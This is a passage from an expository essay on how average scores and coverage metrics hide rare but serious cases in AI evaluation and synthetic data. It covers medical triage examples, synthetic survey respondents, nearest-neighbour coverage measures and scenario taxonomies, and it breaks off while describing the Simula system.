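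A radiologist reviewing the mistakes of a model that looked for 14 conditions in chest X-rays noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain in the image. A drain is the usual treatment, so a patient who has one is already in much less danger. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated.

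Treated and untreated collapsed lungs belong in separate scenario classes. A generator that faithfully copied those X-rays would also produce mostly treated patients, but the total count of collapsed lungs would still look adequate. Clustering partly separated the two groups. Chest drains, which mark treated patients, appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster. The same method separated almost nothing on a set of limb X-rays.

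How common a class is doesn't by itself predict how well a system will do on it. In the limb X-rays, images with metal hardware were fairly rare (11%), but the model recognised them easily, with an AUC of 0.98. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, the most common abnormality the team examined. The study attributes weak performance to poor labels and subtle visual signs as well as low numbers.

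Language models have a similar problem with rare facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how average performance improves with scale while failures on uncommon knowledge persist. It cites a study in which open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in the study's data, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms.

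A formal guarantee can have the same weakness if it covers only an average. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built a system for intensive-care alarms that warn of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. In their data, 71% of these alarms were false. The system can keep an alarm, silence it or refer it to a person. If the alarms are independent of one another, it guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than a chosen share of the silenced alarms are genuine.

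When the limit on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine was set at 5%, the average stayed within it in every run. In recordings with a complete set of signals, 180 of 6,133 silenced alarms were genuine, or 2.9%. In recordings with no usable pulse signal, which made up 6% of the evaluations, 16 of 213 were genuine, or 7.5%, which is 2.6 times as high. The combined share was 3.1%. Even if 137 of the 213 alarms, nearly two thirds, had been genuine, the combined share would still have been just under 5%.

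The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because the counts pool three runs that reuse the same alarms, so the 16 are probably not 16 different alarms. But the risk was higher without a pulse signal in all three runs, at both the 5% limit and a looser 10% limit. Syed and Yasaei point out that the guarantee worked as specified, because it set no limit on the risk within any particular group. A separate guarantee for each group would need more data than they had. They suggest that refusing to silence alarms without a pulse signal would have little downside. This seems sensible, and it only requires someone to have looked at that group separately.

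The X-ray and alarm examples used recorded data. Synthetic data can worsen the problem by shrinking a rare class's share further, as happened to strokes in the clinic's test set. Common items dominate scores that compare whole distributions, as well as accuracy.

### Classes with no weight

A class with no items in the test set is left out of the average. The clinic's synthetic messages include no overdoses or sepsis, so the test doesn't measure how the assistant handles either. Suppose the developers know the real share of every class and correct for it, and the 20% figure is right for the three emergencies they tested. Depending on how the assistant handles the two missing classes, its accuracy on real traffic could be anywhere from 96.6% to 96.8%, and its severity-weighted error per message anywhere from 2.4 to 4.4. Severity weights can't narrow that range, because the missing classes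 have no measured error rate to multiply.

Carefully made tests can also lose whole classes of question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test language models on questions that people find easy, and it began with 23 kinds of task. Kelly and colleagues removed questions that too many people got wrong, that were ambiguous or that had faulty answers. This left no questions about analogies, probability or calculations with dates, so the finished test covers 20 kinds of task. They had good reasons for removing the questions and they list the empty categories openly, but a model that fails at every calculation with dates still loses nothing on the final score.

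In synthetic survey data, the missing items are answers. Companies now sell access to language models that answer surveys as invented people. In October 2026, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* compared 120 of these synthetic respondents with 604 real technology and design professionals. Both groups read a description of a job and named the field it belonged to. Both sets of answers led the consultancy to the same main conclusion, that "UX" (user experience) is still the dominant name. About 70% of the real professionals and 84% of the synthetic respondents used a UX term, but the synthetic respondents gave far fewer distinct answers.

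Part of that last difference comes from sample size. An answer that only one of the 604 people gave has about a 20% chance of appearing in a random sample of 120, so even a perfect imitation would miss most one-off answers. A fair comparison would count distinct answers in samples of equal size. The platform also sometimes reworded the question. The 14-point excess of UX terms doesn't depend on sample size in this way, and it suggests that the less common names were under-represented.

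Some kinds of respondent may be missing because models can't easily be told to imitate them. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, cite evidence that models trained to be helpful are hard to instruct to imitate incapacity. Real people often fail to take up a benefit or a cheaper tariff because they have never heard of it or can't manage the forms. If no synthetic respondent has these problems, a survey of them will overestimate take-up, most of all in the groups where the problems are common.

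### Errors that cancel

Every error lowers accuracy, so errors in one class can't offset errors in another. But synthetic data is often used to estimate a quantity, such as the share of people who hold an opinion, and an estimate that is too high for one group can cancel out one that is too low for another. Suppose two equally large groups support a policy at rates of 30% and 50%, and synthetic respondents put the rates at 10% and 70%. Overall support is 40% in both cases. Kutzner and colleagues note that a synthetic sample can match a population's average and be wrong about every subgroup.

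There is good evidence that language models make errors of this kind. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to answer survey questions as people with given demographic profiles, then compared the answers with two large surveys of real people, one American and one covering 63 countries. When asked for the probability of each answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 closely matched the overall American results, with a difference of 0.017 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different). But for the typical combination of question and demographic trait, the trait explained about ten percentage points more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's. Since the overall results were nearly right while the results for groups were wrong, the groups' errors must have largely cancelled out.

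The models greatly exaggerated some differences between groups. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, and politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers. In the models' answers, it explained up to about 67%. In the international survey, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, while the same groups differed by 74 points in the model's answers.

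Chen and colleagues also worked out what would happen if someone used these answers to decide which group to target. When Sonnet gave single answers instead of probabilities, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. The wrong group came out as the most extreme in 50% of American cases and 72% of international ones. The single answers also matched the overall distributions less well (0.082 and 0.274 on the same scale), so a careful check of the totals might have raised some suspicion, particularly about the international results. All four models in the study are now well behind the best available, but the larger ones exaggerated group differences at least as much as the small ones, which is some reason to doubt that scale alone will fix this.

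The Nielsen Norman Group comparison found too little variety, and Chen and colleagues found differences that were too large. Both can be true of the same model if it gives nearly everyone with a certain profile the answer typical of that profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026) found this pattern in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real European Social Survey participant, and asked two models to answer 15 attitude questions as each participant.

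The profile accounted for 19% of the variation in real people's answers. Measured against the same human variation, it produced 2.4 times as much in one model's answers and 3.2 times as much in the other's. The synthetic answers correlated at only 0.26 and 0.28 with those of the matched person, though even a perfect forecast from the same profile would reach only about 0.44. Repeated runs varied only 12% as much as people with the same profile do, so asking again didn't recover the differences between individuals.

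In a large sample, people who differ from their type in one direction tend to offset those who differ in the other. A dataset can therefore leave out all of these people and still have about the right average, even though they account for many of the unusual cases.

### Averages over repeated tries

An average over several attempts at the same task can also hide occasional failures. The 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* come in 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would get 16 tries in a row right, four on each question in a group. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed the 16-try test for an average of 85.8% of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the 16-try test.

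Some fall was inevitable, because one mistake fails the whole group. If a model made errors at random on 3% of tries, it would pass about 61% of the groups (0.97^16). The best models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. An accuracy of 97% can therefore describe a system that makes occasional random errors, which retrying can reduce, or one that always fails on the same 3% of cases.

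Errors were sometimes concentrated in one variant of a question. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together had 11 in 324. If a test had included only one of those three, the whole group would have looked nearly solved. The single-try average also doesn't show that about 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

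These percentages show how much a high average can leave out, but they aren't failure rates for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they used to develop the test had got it wrong at least once, so difficult questions are more common in the test than in ordinary use.

### When an average is the right number

Plain accuracy is the right summary when all errors do about the same harm and the test set has the same mix of cases as real use. If every error does harm s and accuracy is A, the expected harm per case is s × (1 − A), so the most accurate system also does the least harm. Accuracy may be the right measure for a shop that uses a model to tag photographs of shoes. It also suits a researcher who wants to know the most common name for a profession, which is why Nielsen Norman Group could reach the right conclusion from an unrepresentative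 set of answers. Suchecki and Florès likewise consider synthetic respondents usable for comparing broad segments of a population, but not for studying differences within a segment.

The condition about costs can be relaxed a little. In general:

expected cost = average severity × average error rate + covariance of severity and error rate

The covariance measures whether the system errs more often in the classes where errors are more severe. If it is zero, the average error rate ranks systems correctly even when severity varies widely between classes. For the clinic's assistant, multiplying the average severity of about 6 by the average error rate of about 3.4% gives 0.20. The true severity-weighted error is 4.03, about twenty times as much, and the covariance accounts for the difference.

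Assuming that the covariance is zero would be risky in medicine. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues repeat the rough medical rule that serious diseases are less common than mild ones, and a system usually has fewer examples of uncommon diseases to learn from. The condition about the test mix is easier to satisfy, because developers who know each class's real share can reweight the class accuracies to match, as long as every class has some test items.

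### Are severity weights arbitrary?

The obvious objection to weighting errors by severity is that somebody has to make up the weights. No experiment shows that a missed stroke is 1,000 times as bad as a misfiled prescription request, and a developer could pick weights that make a favoured system look better.

But an unweighted average also involves a choice of weights. It counts a missed stroke the same as a misfiled prescription request, which hardly anyone would defend if they had to write it down. It also weights each class by the number of items the test-makers included. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 204 of the 544 questions are about vision. On the 16-try measure, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Hydrogen overall (73.7% to 68.9%) and on vision (62.4% to 47.9%), but lost on mathematical and symbolic tasks (83.3% to 93.3%). The margins of error are wide, but fewer vision questions could easily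 have reversed the overall order.

The exact weight often affects the decision less than the objection implies. In the clinic example, emergencies account for most of the expected loss at any weight above about 7.5, and version B has a lower expected loss than version A at any weight of 1 or more. Someone who thinks 1,000 is absurd can use 20 and reach the same decision. Developers can run this check for any set of weights. If the decision changes within a reasonable range, they have found a disagreement about values that using the average would have settled without anyone noticing.

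The benchmark that Syed and Yasaei used already applies a moderate weight, counting a missed genuine alarm as five errors and a false alarm as one. With the threshold chosen to do well on that score, their model recognised 97.1% of genuine alarms and 81.7% of false ones. At a weight of five, emergencies would account for about 40% of the clinic assistant's weighted error total.

A better objection is that adding up penalties can reward absurd behaviour. An assistant that marked every message as an emergency would get all the common messages wrong, but by the weights above its penalty would be 0.995 per message, a quarter of the current assistant's. Nurses who received 10,000 urgent messages would soon stop treating any of them as urgent, a problem intensive-care staff already have with false alarms. The harm from one false alarm depends on how many others there are, which a fixed weight of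 1 doesn't reflect. Developers can cap the number of false alarms or compare only systems that raise a similar number.

Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. If the 15 emergencies in the clinic's test set stand in for all emergencies, one more or one fewer error among them changes the estimated cost by about 0.33, eleven times the cost of all the assistant's errors on common messages. A severity-weighted cost therefore needs many more emergencies than an average does, and it needs an interval for each small class to show how uncertain that class's error rate is.

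## Measuring coverage against real data

The most direct way to find out what a synthetic dataset lacks is to compare it with real data. If the real items have labels, such as diagnoses, this only requires counting the labels that appear in both datasets. Free text and images often have no suitable labels, so researchers measure distances between items instead. Either way, the result depends heavily on how many items each dataset contains.

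### Counting diagnoses

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation*, tested five generators of synthetic health records trained on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The training data contained 45,517 patients and 6,955 different diagnosis codes. Each generator produced about 10,000 synthetic patients, and none produced much more than half of the codes.

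| Generator | Synthetic patients | Different codes produced | Share of the 6,955 real codes | Overall fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 9,989 | 3,849 | 55.3% | 0.95 |
| MedGAN | 9,622 | 2,429 | 34.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT baseline | 10,000 | 2,244 | 32.3% | 0.87 |
| PromptEHR | 10,000 | 1,772 | 25.5% | 0.87 |
| CorGAN | 10,000 | 1,467 | 21.1% | 0.62 |

The last column compares the share of real patients who have each code with the share of synthetic patients who have it, where 1 is a perfect match. MedGAN has the best fit of the five but omitted about 65% of the codes. This is possible because the fit depends on squared errors. If the generator drops a code that one patient in 10,000 has, the squared error is 0.0001². An error of one percentage point on a common code adds 0.01², which is 10,000 times as much.

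Jiang and colleagues also sorted the codes by frequency into ten equal groups and measured the fit within each. The fit was strong for the most common tenth but fell steeply from the fifth group onward, and for CorGAN and the GPT baseline it was close to zero by the seventh. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was 0.025 for both HALO and MedGAN, although HALO produced 1,420 more codes.

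The level of detail in the codes matters as much as the choice of measure. Earlier comparisons often kept only the first three digits of each code, which merges the 6,955 codes into 1,071 categories. Category 427 then contains both sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat that is often harmless, and ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment. A generator that produced only sinus tachycardia would still count as covering the category.

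The way the generators choose codes may explain part of the loss. HALO draws each code with the probability the model gives it, with no cut-off. The GPT baseline cuts off unlikely codes with top-k and top-p sampling. PromptEHR uses top-p sampling and also multiplies each code's probability by the square of its real frequency, to match real frequencies better. But if the model's probabilities already matched those frequencies, this step would cube them before rescaling, and a code ten times rarer than another would become a thousand times rarer. The benchmark didn't vary these settings separately, so we can't tell from it how much they contributed.

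### Why the samples need to be the same size

The missing 45% of codes can't all be attributed to HALO, because the benchmark compared about 10,000 synthetic patients with 45,517 real ones, and a random sample of 10,000 real patients would miss some codes too. If only one real patient has a certain code, the chance that the sample includes that patient is 10,000/45,517, or about 22%. If ten patients have the code, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 92%. The number of codes a real sample would miss depends on how many codes are that rare, and the benchmark doesn't compare HALO with such a sample.

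The results by frequency have the same problem. If each code in the rarest tenth appeared in only one real patient, all of those codes would be equally common, leaving no differences in frequency for a generator to match. Even a perfect generator would then show some of the collapse in fit.

The comparison between generators is sounder, because all five produced about the same number of patients. HALO's 9,989 patients had 3,849 codes among them, so sample size can't explain why CorGAN produced only 1,467.

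A size-matched control separates the two explanations. The researcher draws a real sample as large as the synthetic dataset, measures how much of the remaining real data it covers, and repeats this many times to see how much coverage varies. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (Lin, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) uses this control for caseworkers' notes about their clients. The real notes came from a US agency that helps people with housing. The synthetic dataset had 3,137 notes about 87 invented clients, 54 of whom had more than one note.

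Lin and colleagues used 33 numbers to describe each client who had several notes, such as the length of the case and the share of notes that mention a crisis. They counted a real client as covered if at least one synthetic client lay within a fixed distance, which they set to the median distance from a real client to the nearest other real client.

| Clients | Covered by the synthetic clients | Covered by an equally small real sample | Range in 95% of real samples |
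|---|---|---|---|
| Several notes (54 synthetic, 1,331 real) | 4.3% | 18.6% | 13.6% to 22.2% |
| One note (33 synthetic, 350 real) | 26.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% to 36.6% |

Measured against the control, the synthetic clients with several notes cover about a quarter of what real clients would, which is a serious shortfall. For clients with one note, the synthetic figure falls within the range for real samples, so there is no clear evidence of a shortfall. Without the control, 4.3% would look like an almost total failure and 26.3% would look poor.

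The control also shows that even real data would not score 100%. Because the chosen distance is a median, only half of the real clients have another real client within it, so 1,331 new clients from the same population would cover only about half of the existing ones. When Lin and colleagues slightly more than doubled the distance, the coverage of clients with several notes rose from 4.3% to 81.6%. A coverage figure based on distance therefore means little without the distance used and a result for real data at that distance.

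Coverage can also be low when no whole kind of client is missing. About 42% of the real notes named other people whom the caseworker had contacted, compared with 7% of the synthetic ones. Next steps appeared in 42% of real notes and 16% of synthetic ones. Both differences affect the numbers that describe a client, so a synthetic client could resemble a real one in every other way and still be too far away to count. Conversely, a coarse check can miss a real gap. When the team divided the real clients with several notes into four broad groups, every group contained a reasonable number of synthetic clients, but Lin and colleagues point out that something could still be missing.

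A researcher who receives 10,000 synthetic patients needs the raw count, because it doesn't matter to them why a diagnosis is missing. A developer who wants to improve the generator needs the comparison with an equally large real sample. The developer can also generate more patients and count again. If new codes keep appearing, the first sample was too small to include everything the generator can produce. If the count levels off early, the generator probably can't produce the remaining codes.

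### Measures based on nearest neighbours

Lin and colleagues chose their 33 numbers by hand. For images and text, researchers more often use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to each item so that similar items lie close together. They then check which real items have synthetic items nearby. Most measures define "nearby" with a separate radius for each item, because items lie closer together in some regions than in others. This radius is usually the distance from the item to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same dataset, where k is a small number such as 5.

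Precision and recall, in the version that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019, use these radii as follows:

precision = share of synthetic items that lie within the radius of at least one real item

recall = share of real items that lie within the radius of at least one synthetic item

Precision measures realism and recall measures coverage. Naeem and colleagues proposed a different measure of coverage in 2020, which draws the radius around the real items instead:

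nearest-neighbour coverage = share of real items that have at least one synthetic item within their own radius

A small example shows why the change matters. Suppose an embedding places patients' messages on a line. Five real messages about coughs lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three about overdoses lie at 10, 11 and 12. With k = 2, the cough messages have radii of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the overdose messages have radii of 2, 1 and 2. Generator A produces seven messages about coughs, at 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4, and one about an overdose, at 11. Generator B produces the same seven cough messages and an eighth at 3.5, but none about overdoses.

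Generator A's overdose lies within the radius of all three real overdoses, so nearest-neighbour coverage is 8 out of 8, or 100%. Generator B has no synthetic message near the overdoses, so its coverage is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Recall is also 100% for A and 62.5% for B. Suppose, however, that Generator A writes gibberish at 20 instead of an overdose at 11. The gibberish's second-nearest synthetic neighbour is the cough at 3, so its radius is 17. That radius includes all three real overdoses, so recall stays at 100%. Nearest-neighbour coverage correctly falls to 62.5%, because a strange synthetic item can't enlarge the radius of a real one.

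Nearest-neighbour coverage can also fail to detect that a rare class is missing when the real data contains too few examples of it. Suppose the real data contained only two overdoses, at 10 and 11. The second-nearest real neighbour of each would then be the cough at 4, so their radii would grow to 6 and 7. Generator B's cough at 4 falls within both radii, so its coverage would be 100% even though it generated no overdoses. In general, this measure can reliably detect the absence of a class that stands apart from the rest only if the real data contains at least k + 1 examples of it, or six when k = 5.

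Alaa and colleagues proposed another measure, β-recall, in 2022. They train a network to place the data inside a sphere, then take the smallest sphere that contains a share β of the synthetic items, such as the most typical 50%. R(β) is the share of real items whose nearest synthetic item from that sphere lies within the real item's own radius. If the two distributions match, R(β) should be close to β at every level. The integrated score is 1 minus twice the average gap between R(β) and β, or 1 − 2 × ∫|R(β) − β| dβ, taken from 0 to 1.

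### Counting how many synthetic items are nearby

A single synthetic overdose was enough to cover three real ones in the example. Two newer measures also check whether there are enough synthetic items. Clipped coverage, which Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, introduced, gives each real item partial credit:

raw clipped coverage = average over real items of min(cᵢ/k, 1)

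Here cᵢ is the number of synthetic items within the radius of real item i. The cap at 1 prevents extra synthetic items in one place from making up for gaps elsewhere. For Generator A, each of the five coughs has at least two synthetic neighbours and scores 1, while each overdose has one and scores 0.5. The raw result is 6.5/8, or about 81%.

Even a perfect generator wouldn't get a raw score of 1, because chance leaves some real items with fewer than k synthetic neighbours. For large, equally sized datasets and k = 5, the expected raw score is about 0.75. Salvy and colleagues calculate the expected score for every mixture of real items and noise, and use these expected scores to convert the raw score into a final one. A final score of 0.8 means the dataset covers the real data as well as a mixture of 80% real items and 20% noise.

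*CADMA* (2026) instead pairs each real item with at most one synthetic item within its radius, uses each synthetic item at most once, and finds the largest possible number of pairs. It also caps every radius at the average radius, which removes the blind spot in the example with two overdoses.

capacity-aware coverage = number of pairs / number of real items

mode-dropping score = nearest-neighbour coverage − capacity-aware coverage

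The second formula uses the same capped radii for both terms. The table gives the results for the two generators.

| Measure | Generator A (one overdose) | Generator B (none) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 62.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | 100% | 62.5% |
| Raw clipped coverage | 81% | 62.5% |
| Capacity-aware coverage | 75% | 62.5% |
| Mode-dropping score | 25% | 0% |

The "mode dropping" score in the last row could easily mislead readers. It falls from 25% to zero when the last overdose disappears, even though the term often means that a whole cluster of items has disappeared. By design, *CADMA* leaves wholly uncovered real items out of this score and counts them only as a loss of coverage. Developers looking for missing classes should therefore use the coverage score.

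### Plausible items that cover little

Precision can be high while recall is low, as in the case notes. Lin and colleagues measured both on embeddings of individual notes and, as a control, compared two separate samples of 2,000 real notes.

| Measure | Synthetic against real | Real against real | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.690 | 0.806 | 86% |
| Recall | 0.144 | 0.800 | 18% |
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | 0.566 | 0.971 | 58% |

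Most of the synthetic notes lie close to real ones, but measured by recall, they cover only a small part of the real range. A second embedding gave a similar pattern, with precision and recall ratios of 98% and 26%. Seven of eight social workers mistook a short synthetic note for a real one, but seven of the eight also recognised a longer synthetic note as artificial.

Recall and nearest-neighbour coverage are supposed to measure the same thing, but the recall ratio is 18% and the coverage ratio is 58%. Their definitions explain at least why recall is lower. Recall counts the real notes that fall within the radii around synthetic notes, and those radii are small if the synthetic notes cluster tightly. Coverage uses the radii around real notes, which don't shrink in this way. Neither ratio is the true share of missing notes, and reporting only one would give a quite different impression from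 reporting only the other.

The synthetic notes were still of some use despite their low coverage. A classifier trained on them to recognise a client's main need scored 83% as well on real notes as one trained on real notes. But that score covers only 18 kinds of need, so it can't show whether anything rarer is missing.

Some published figures can be mistaken for coverage because they use the number of synthetic items as the denominator. Such figures, including precision, don't measure how much of the real range the generator reached. Suppose a team generates 1,000 car crashes and calls the share that count as extreme the "coverage rate". A thousand copies of one extreme crash would score 100%. To measure coverage, the team would have to calculate what share of the real kinds of extreme crash appear among the synthetic ones.

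### The case that all these measures are flawed

By 2025 there was good reason to distrust all these measures. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs, each with one measure of realism and one of coverage. They built 15 simple artificial situations in which the right behaviour is known, and wrote programs to decide whether each measure passed. The coverage measures were tested against 30 criteria. Nearest-neighbour coverage and one other measure passed 13 each, and the other four passed 9 or 10.

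Every measure failed a test that is especially relevant to rare cases, in which the real and synthetic data differed completely in one dimension and matched in many others. They failed because a large difference in one dimension barely changes a distance computed over many. If two items differ at random in 1,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, the distance between them is typically about √2,000, or 44.7. An additional difference of 5 in one dimension, which is five standard deviations, raises the distance only to √2,025, or 45.0. A message about a stroke may differ from one about a headache mainly in a single detail, such as a drooping face. An embedding that gives that detail little weight will place the two close together, and messages about ordinary headaches will then count as covering the strokes. β-recall came closest to passing, and Räisä and colleagues suggest that its trained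 embedding was the reason.

All the coverage measures also changed with the size of the datasets, some even at around 10,000 items. Most of the measures run from 0 to 1 in theory, but they often did not come close to those limits in extreme cases where they should have. The paper therefore concludes that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

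Räisä and colleagues discuss the objections that artificial tests are much simpler than real data and that an imperfect measure can still be useful. They reply that a measure which fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complex data, and that users need to know which failures apply to them. I don't think either point settles the matter for missing classes, because even the tests of lost clusters were lenient. The data had ten equally common clusters, and in one test the generator lost nine of them one by one. To pass, a measure had to fall by at least 0.1 by the time about half the clusters had gone, and by at least 0.2 by the end. A measure could pass that test and still be useless for finding a class that makes up one case in a thousand.

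A size-matched control addresses part of the criticism. If the same measure, embedding and sample size give 0.80 for real data and 0.14 for synthetic data, the gap can't come from the number of items. The control can't show differences in details that the embedding doesn't capture, because both comparisons leave them out.

Salvy and colleagues designed clipped coverage partly in response to this critique. On the same tests, it passed 14 of the 30 criteria, only one more than the best older measure. They dispute four of the failures. In two, it scored 0.947 and 0.941 against a required 0.95, and in the other two, they argue that the criterion is wrong for this kind of measure. Even if they are right about all four, it still fails 12, including the test with one differing dimension. Its main advantage is that its scores have a clear meaning.

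### Can these measures detect a rare class?

Salvy and colleagues also ran a test with a missing class. They took 20,000 real photographs from eight classes and used another 20,000 from the same classes in place of synthetic data. They then added up to 2,500 photographs of trucks to the real set only. Clipped coverage fell as the number of trucks grew, while their measure of realism correctly stayed level.

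The paper reports that clipped coverage responded even when trucks made up a tiny share of the real set, probably about 0.125%, or 25 trucks beside 20,000 other photographs. The paper gives this share as 0.00125%, which would be a quarter of one photograph. Its percentages appear to be a hundred times too small, since it also gives 2,500 trucks beside 20,000 other photographs as 0.125% instead of 12.5%.

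The same gap would be much harder to spot in practice, where a developer usually has one synthetic dataset and one score. The experimenters knew that trucks were missing and could watch the score fall as they added more. According to Salvy and colleagues, the random variation in clipped coverage has a standard deviation of just under 0.01 with 50,000 items and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which implies about 0.015 with 20,000. A missing class with a share of 0.001 lowers the score by only about 0.001, much less than that variation. Coverage measures are themselves averages over real items, so they hide small classes just as accuracy does.

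A coverage score can rise as a generator becomes narrower. Salvy and colleagues tested an image generator while restricting it to more typical pictures of bedrooms. Moderate restriction raised clipped coverage because common kinds of bedroom that previously had too few synthetic images nearby now had enough. The score fell only under stronger restriction, when many real images no longer had any synthetic neighbours.

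Unrealistic items also lower coverage, even if no class is missing. A chest X-ray generator scored 0.03 for clipped coverage and 0.06 for the matching measure of realism. If almost none of its images resemble real X-rays, almost no real X-ray can have a synthetic neighbour, whatever diseases the images are meant to show.

For rare cases, the individual results are more useful than the average. Every measure that uses a radius around real items also produces a list of the real items with no synthetic item nearby. If a clinic's list includes all its real overdose messages, the synthetic data doesn't cover overdoses, even if the overall score is 99.9%.

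### Presence and proportion again

Newer measures do better in published tests partly because the correct coverage in those tests depends on proportions. In one test, *CADMA* starts with seven equal clusters and gradually moves synthetic items from six of them into the seventh. The paper assumes that the correct coverage falls in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. Across four similar tests, capacity-aware coverage differed from the correct answer by 0.027 on average and clipped coverage by 0.035, compared with 0.209 for nearest-neighbour coverage and 0.213 for recall.

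But halfway through that test, all seven clusters are still present. A measure of presence that stayed at 1 would be correct, but it would fail the test. Whether that is a fault depends on what the dataset is for.

The clinic's test set of 10,000 messages had no overdoses or sepsis and only half the proper number of the other three emergencies. Suppose an ideal embedding keeps the 20 classes apart, so that real and synthetic messages can be paired whenever they belong to the same class. The set's capacity-aware coverage would still be 99.65%. Now suppose the developers replace it with 500 messages from each class, and that the 15 common classes are equally frequent in real use. The new set includes every emergency in large numbers, but its capacity-aware coverage would be only 75.5%, because it has too few messages from common classes such as coughs and repeat prescriptions.

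A developer who used this score to choose between the two sets would pick the one with no overdoses. Capacity-aware and clipped coverage suit synthetic records that stand in for real ones, where the proportions matter. For a test set that deliberately contains extra emergencies, nearest-neighbour coverage or a count by class works better.

### What the real data lack

None of these methods can detect a missing case if the real data lacks it too. The 6,955 codes in the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues are the codes that occurred among one set of intensive-care patients. A generator could produce all of them and still lack every diagnosis that none of those patients had. The case notes came from one agency between 2016 and 2022, so a synthetic dataset that covered all of that agency's clients might still be missing people whom other agencies see every week.

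Measuring coverage against real data works worst for the rarest classes. If none of a clinic's real messages mention an overdose, its synthetic messages could cover the real ones perfectly without mentioning one either. Adding a synthetic message about an overdose wouldn't improve coverage, and it would probably lower precision because no real message would be near it.

A fair comparison needs real data that the generator never saw, because a generator that copied its training records exactly would score perfectly against those records. Collecting more real data, from more places and over a longer period, captures more rare cases but can't capture them all. To account for cases missing from the real sample, developers need a list of scenarios based on other knowledge or an estimate of how much the sample missed.

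## Listing scenario classes and counting combinations

A scenario taxonomy is a written tree of scenario classes, from broad headings to specific leaves. It can include cases that are missing from the data. For example, a clinic can list overdoses even if it has never received a message about one. The taxonomy therefore gives coverage a denominator that doesn't depend on which cases turned up in a sample, although it does depend on who wrote the tree and how finely they divided it.

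### Building the tree

The first step in building a taxonomy is to choose factors, which are features of a situation that can change what the system should do. Age is a factor for the clinic's assistant because a fever is usually minor in a schoolchild but urgent in a baby under three months. A recent blow to the head is also a factor, because vomiting after one may mean a brain injury. The day of the week isn't a factor unless the clinic handles messages differently at weekends. The next step is to split each factor into values, with boundaries where the right response changes, so age should be split at three months rather than at every tenth birthday.

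Real data can suggest some factors. Incident reports are a good second source because they describe situations that have already caused harm, often ones that no routine sample contains. Written rules, such as triage guidelines and traffic law, specify which conditions call for a different response. Experts can add near misses that nobody reported.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, advise developers of language-model applications to start by guessing how the application might fail, then choose factors that target those failures. For a recipe app, the factors might be dietary restriction, cuisine and the complexity of the request. The developer writes 20 combinations by hand, a language model adds more, and a separate prompt turns each combination into a message. They say that simply asking a model for test queries produces generic, repetitive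 ones. This advice comes from practice, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the narrow range of exam questions that Lingo and Chhajer measured.

Splitting should stop when the parts call for the same behaviour and errors in them would be equally serious, unless a model could handle one part correctly and fail on another. Strokes and severe allergic reactions, for example, need the same response but should stay separate for this reason. Splitting further can distort the coverage figure. Suppose a dataset covers nine of ten classes, or 90%, and the missing class is overdose. If someone divides one of the other nine into eleven kinds of cough, all of which the dataset contains, coverage rises to 19 out of 20, or 95%, even though the dataset is unchanged and still has no overdoses.

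### How Simula builds and uses a taxonomy

Writing a large tree by hand takes a long time, so developers increasingly have a language model do it. The most thoroughly described system is Simula, which Davidson, Seguin and colleagues built at Google and presented in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026). Their running example is a dataset of stories about cats.

Simula starts from a written description of the dataset, sample data, or both. A model proposes factors, such as type of cat, story format and intended audience, and a person or a model accepts or rejects each one. The model then expands each factor into a tree, one level at a time, so "domestic" leads to "shorthair" and "shorthair" to "British shorthair". For each node, the model is given the node's ancestors and siblings and proposes children several times, because repeated attempts produce less obvious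 ones. In a separate call, the model critiques the combined proposals and adds, removes, merges or edits nodes. After finishing a level, it can also write a plan for the next one, which keeps the branches at a similar level of detail. If the model omits big wild cats at the first level, the tree will also lack every leaf that would have come under them.

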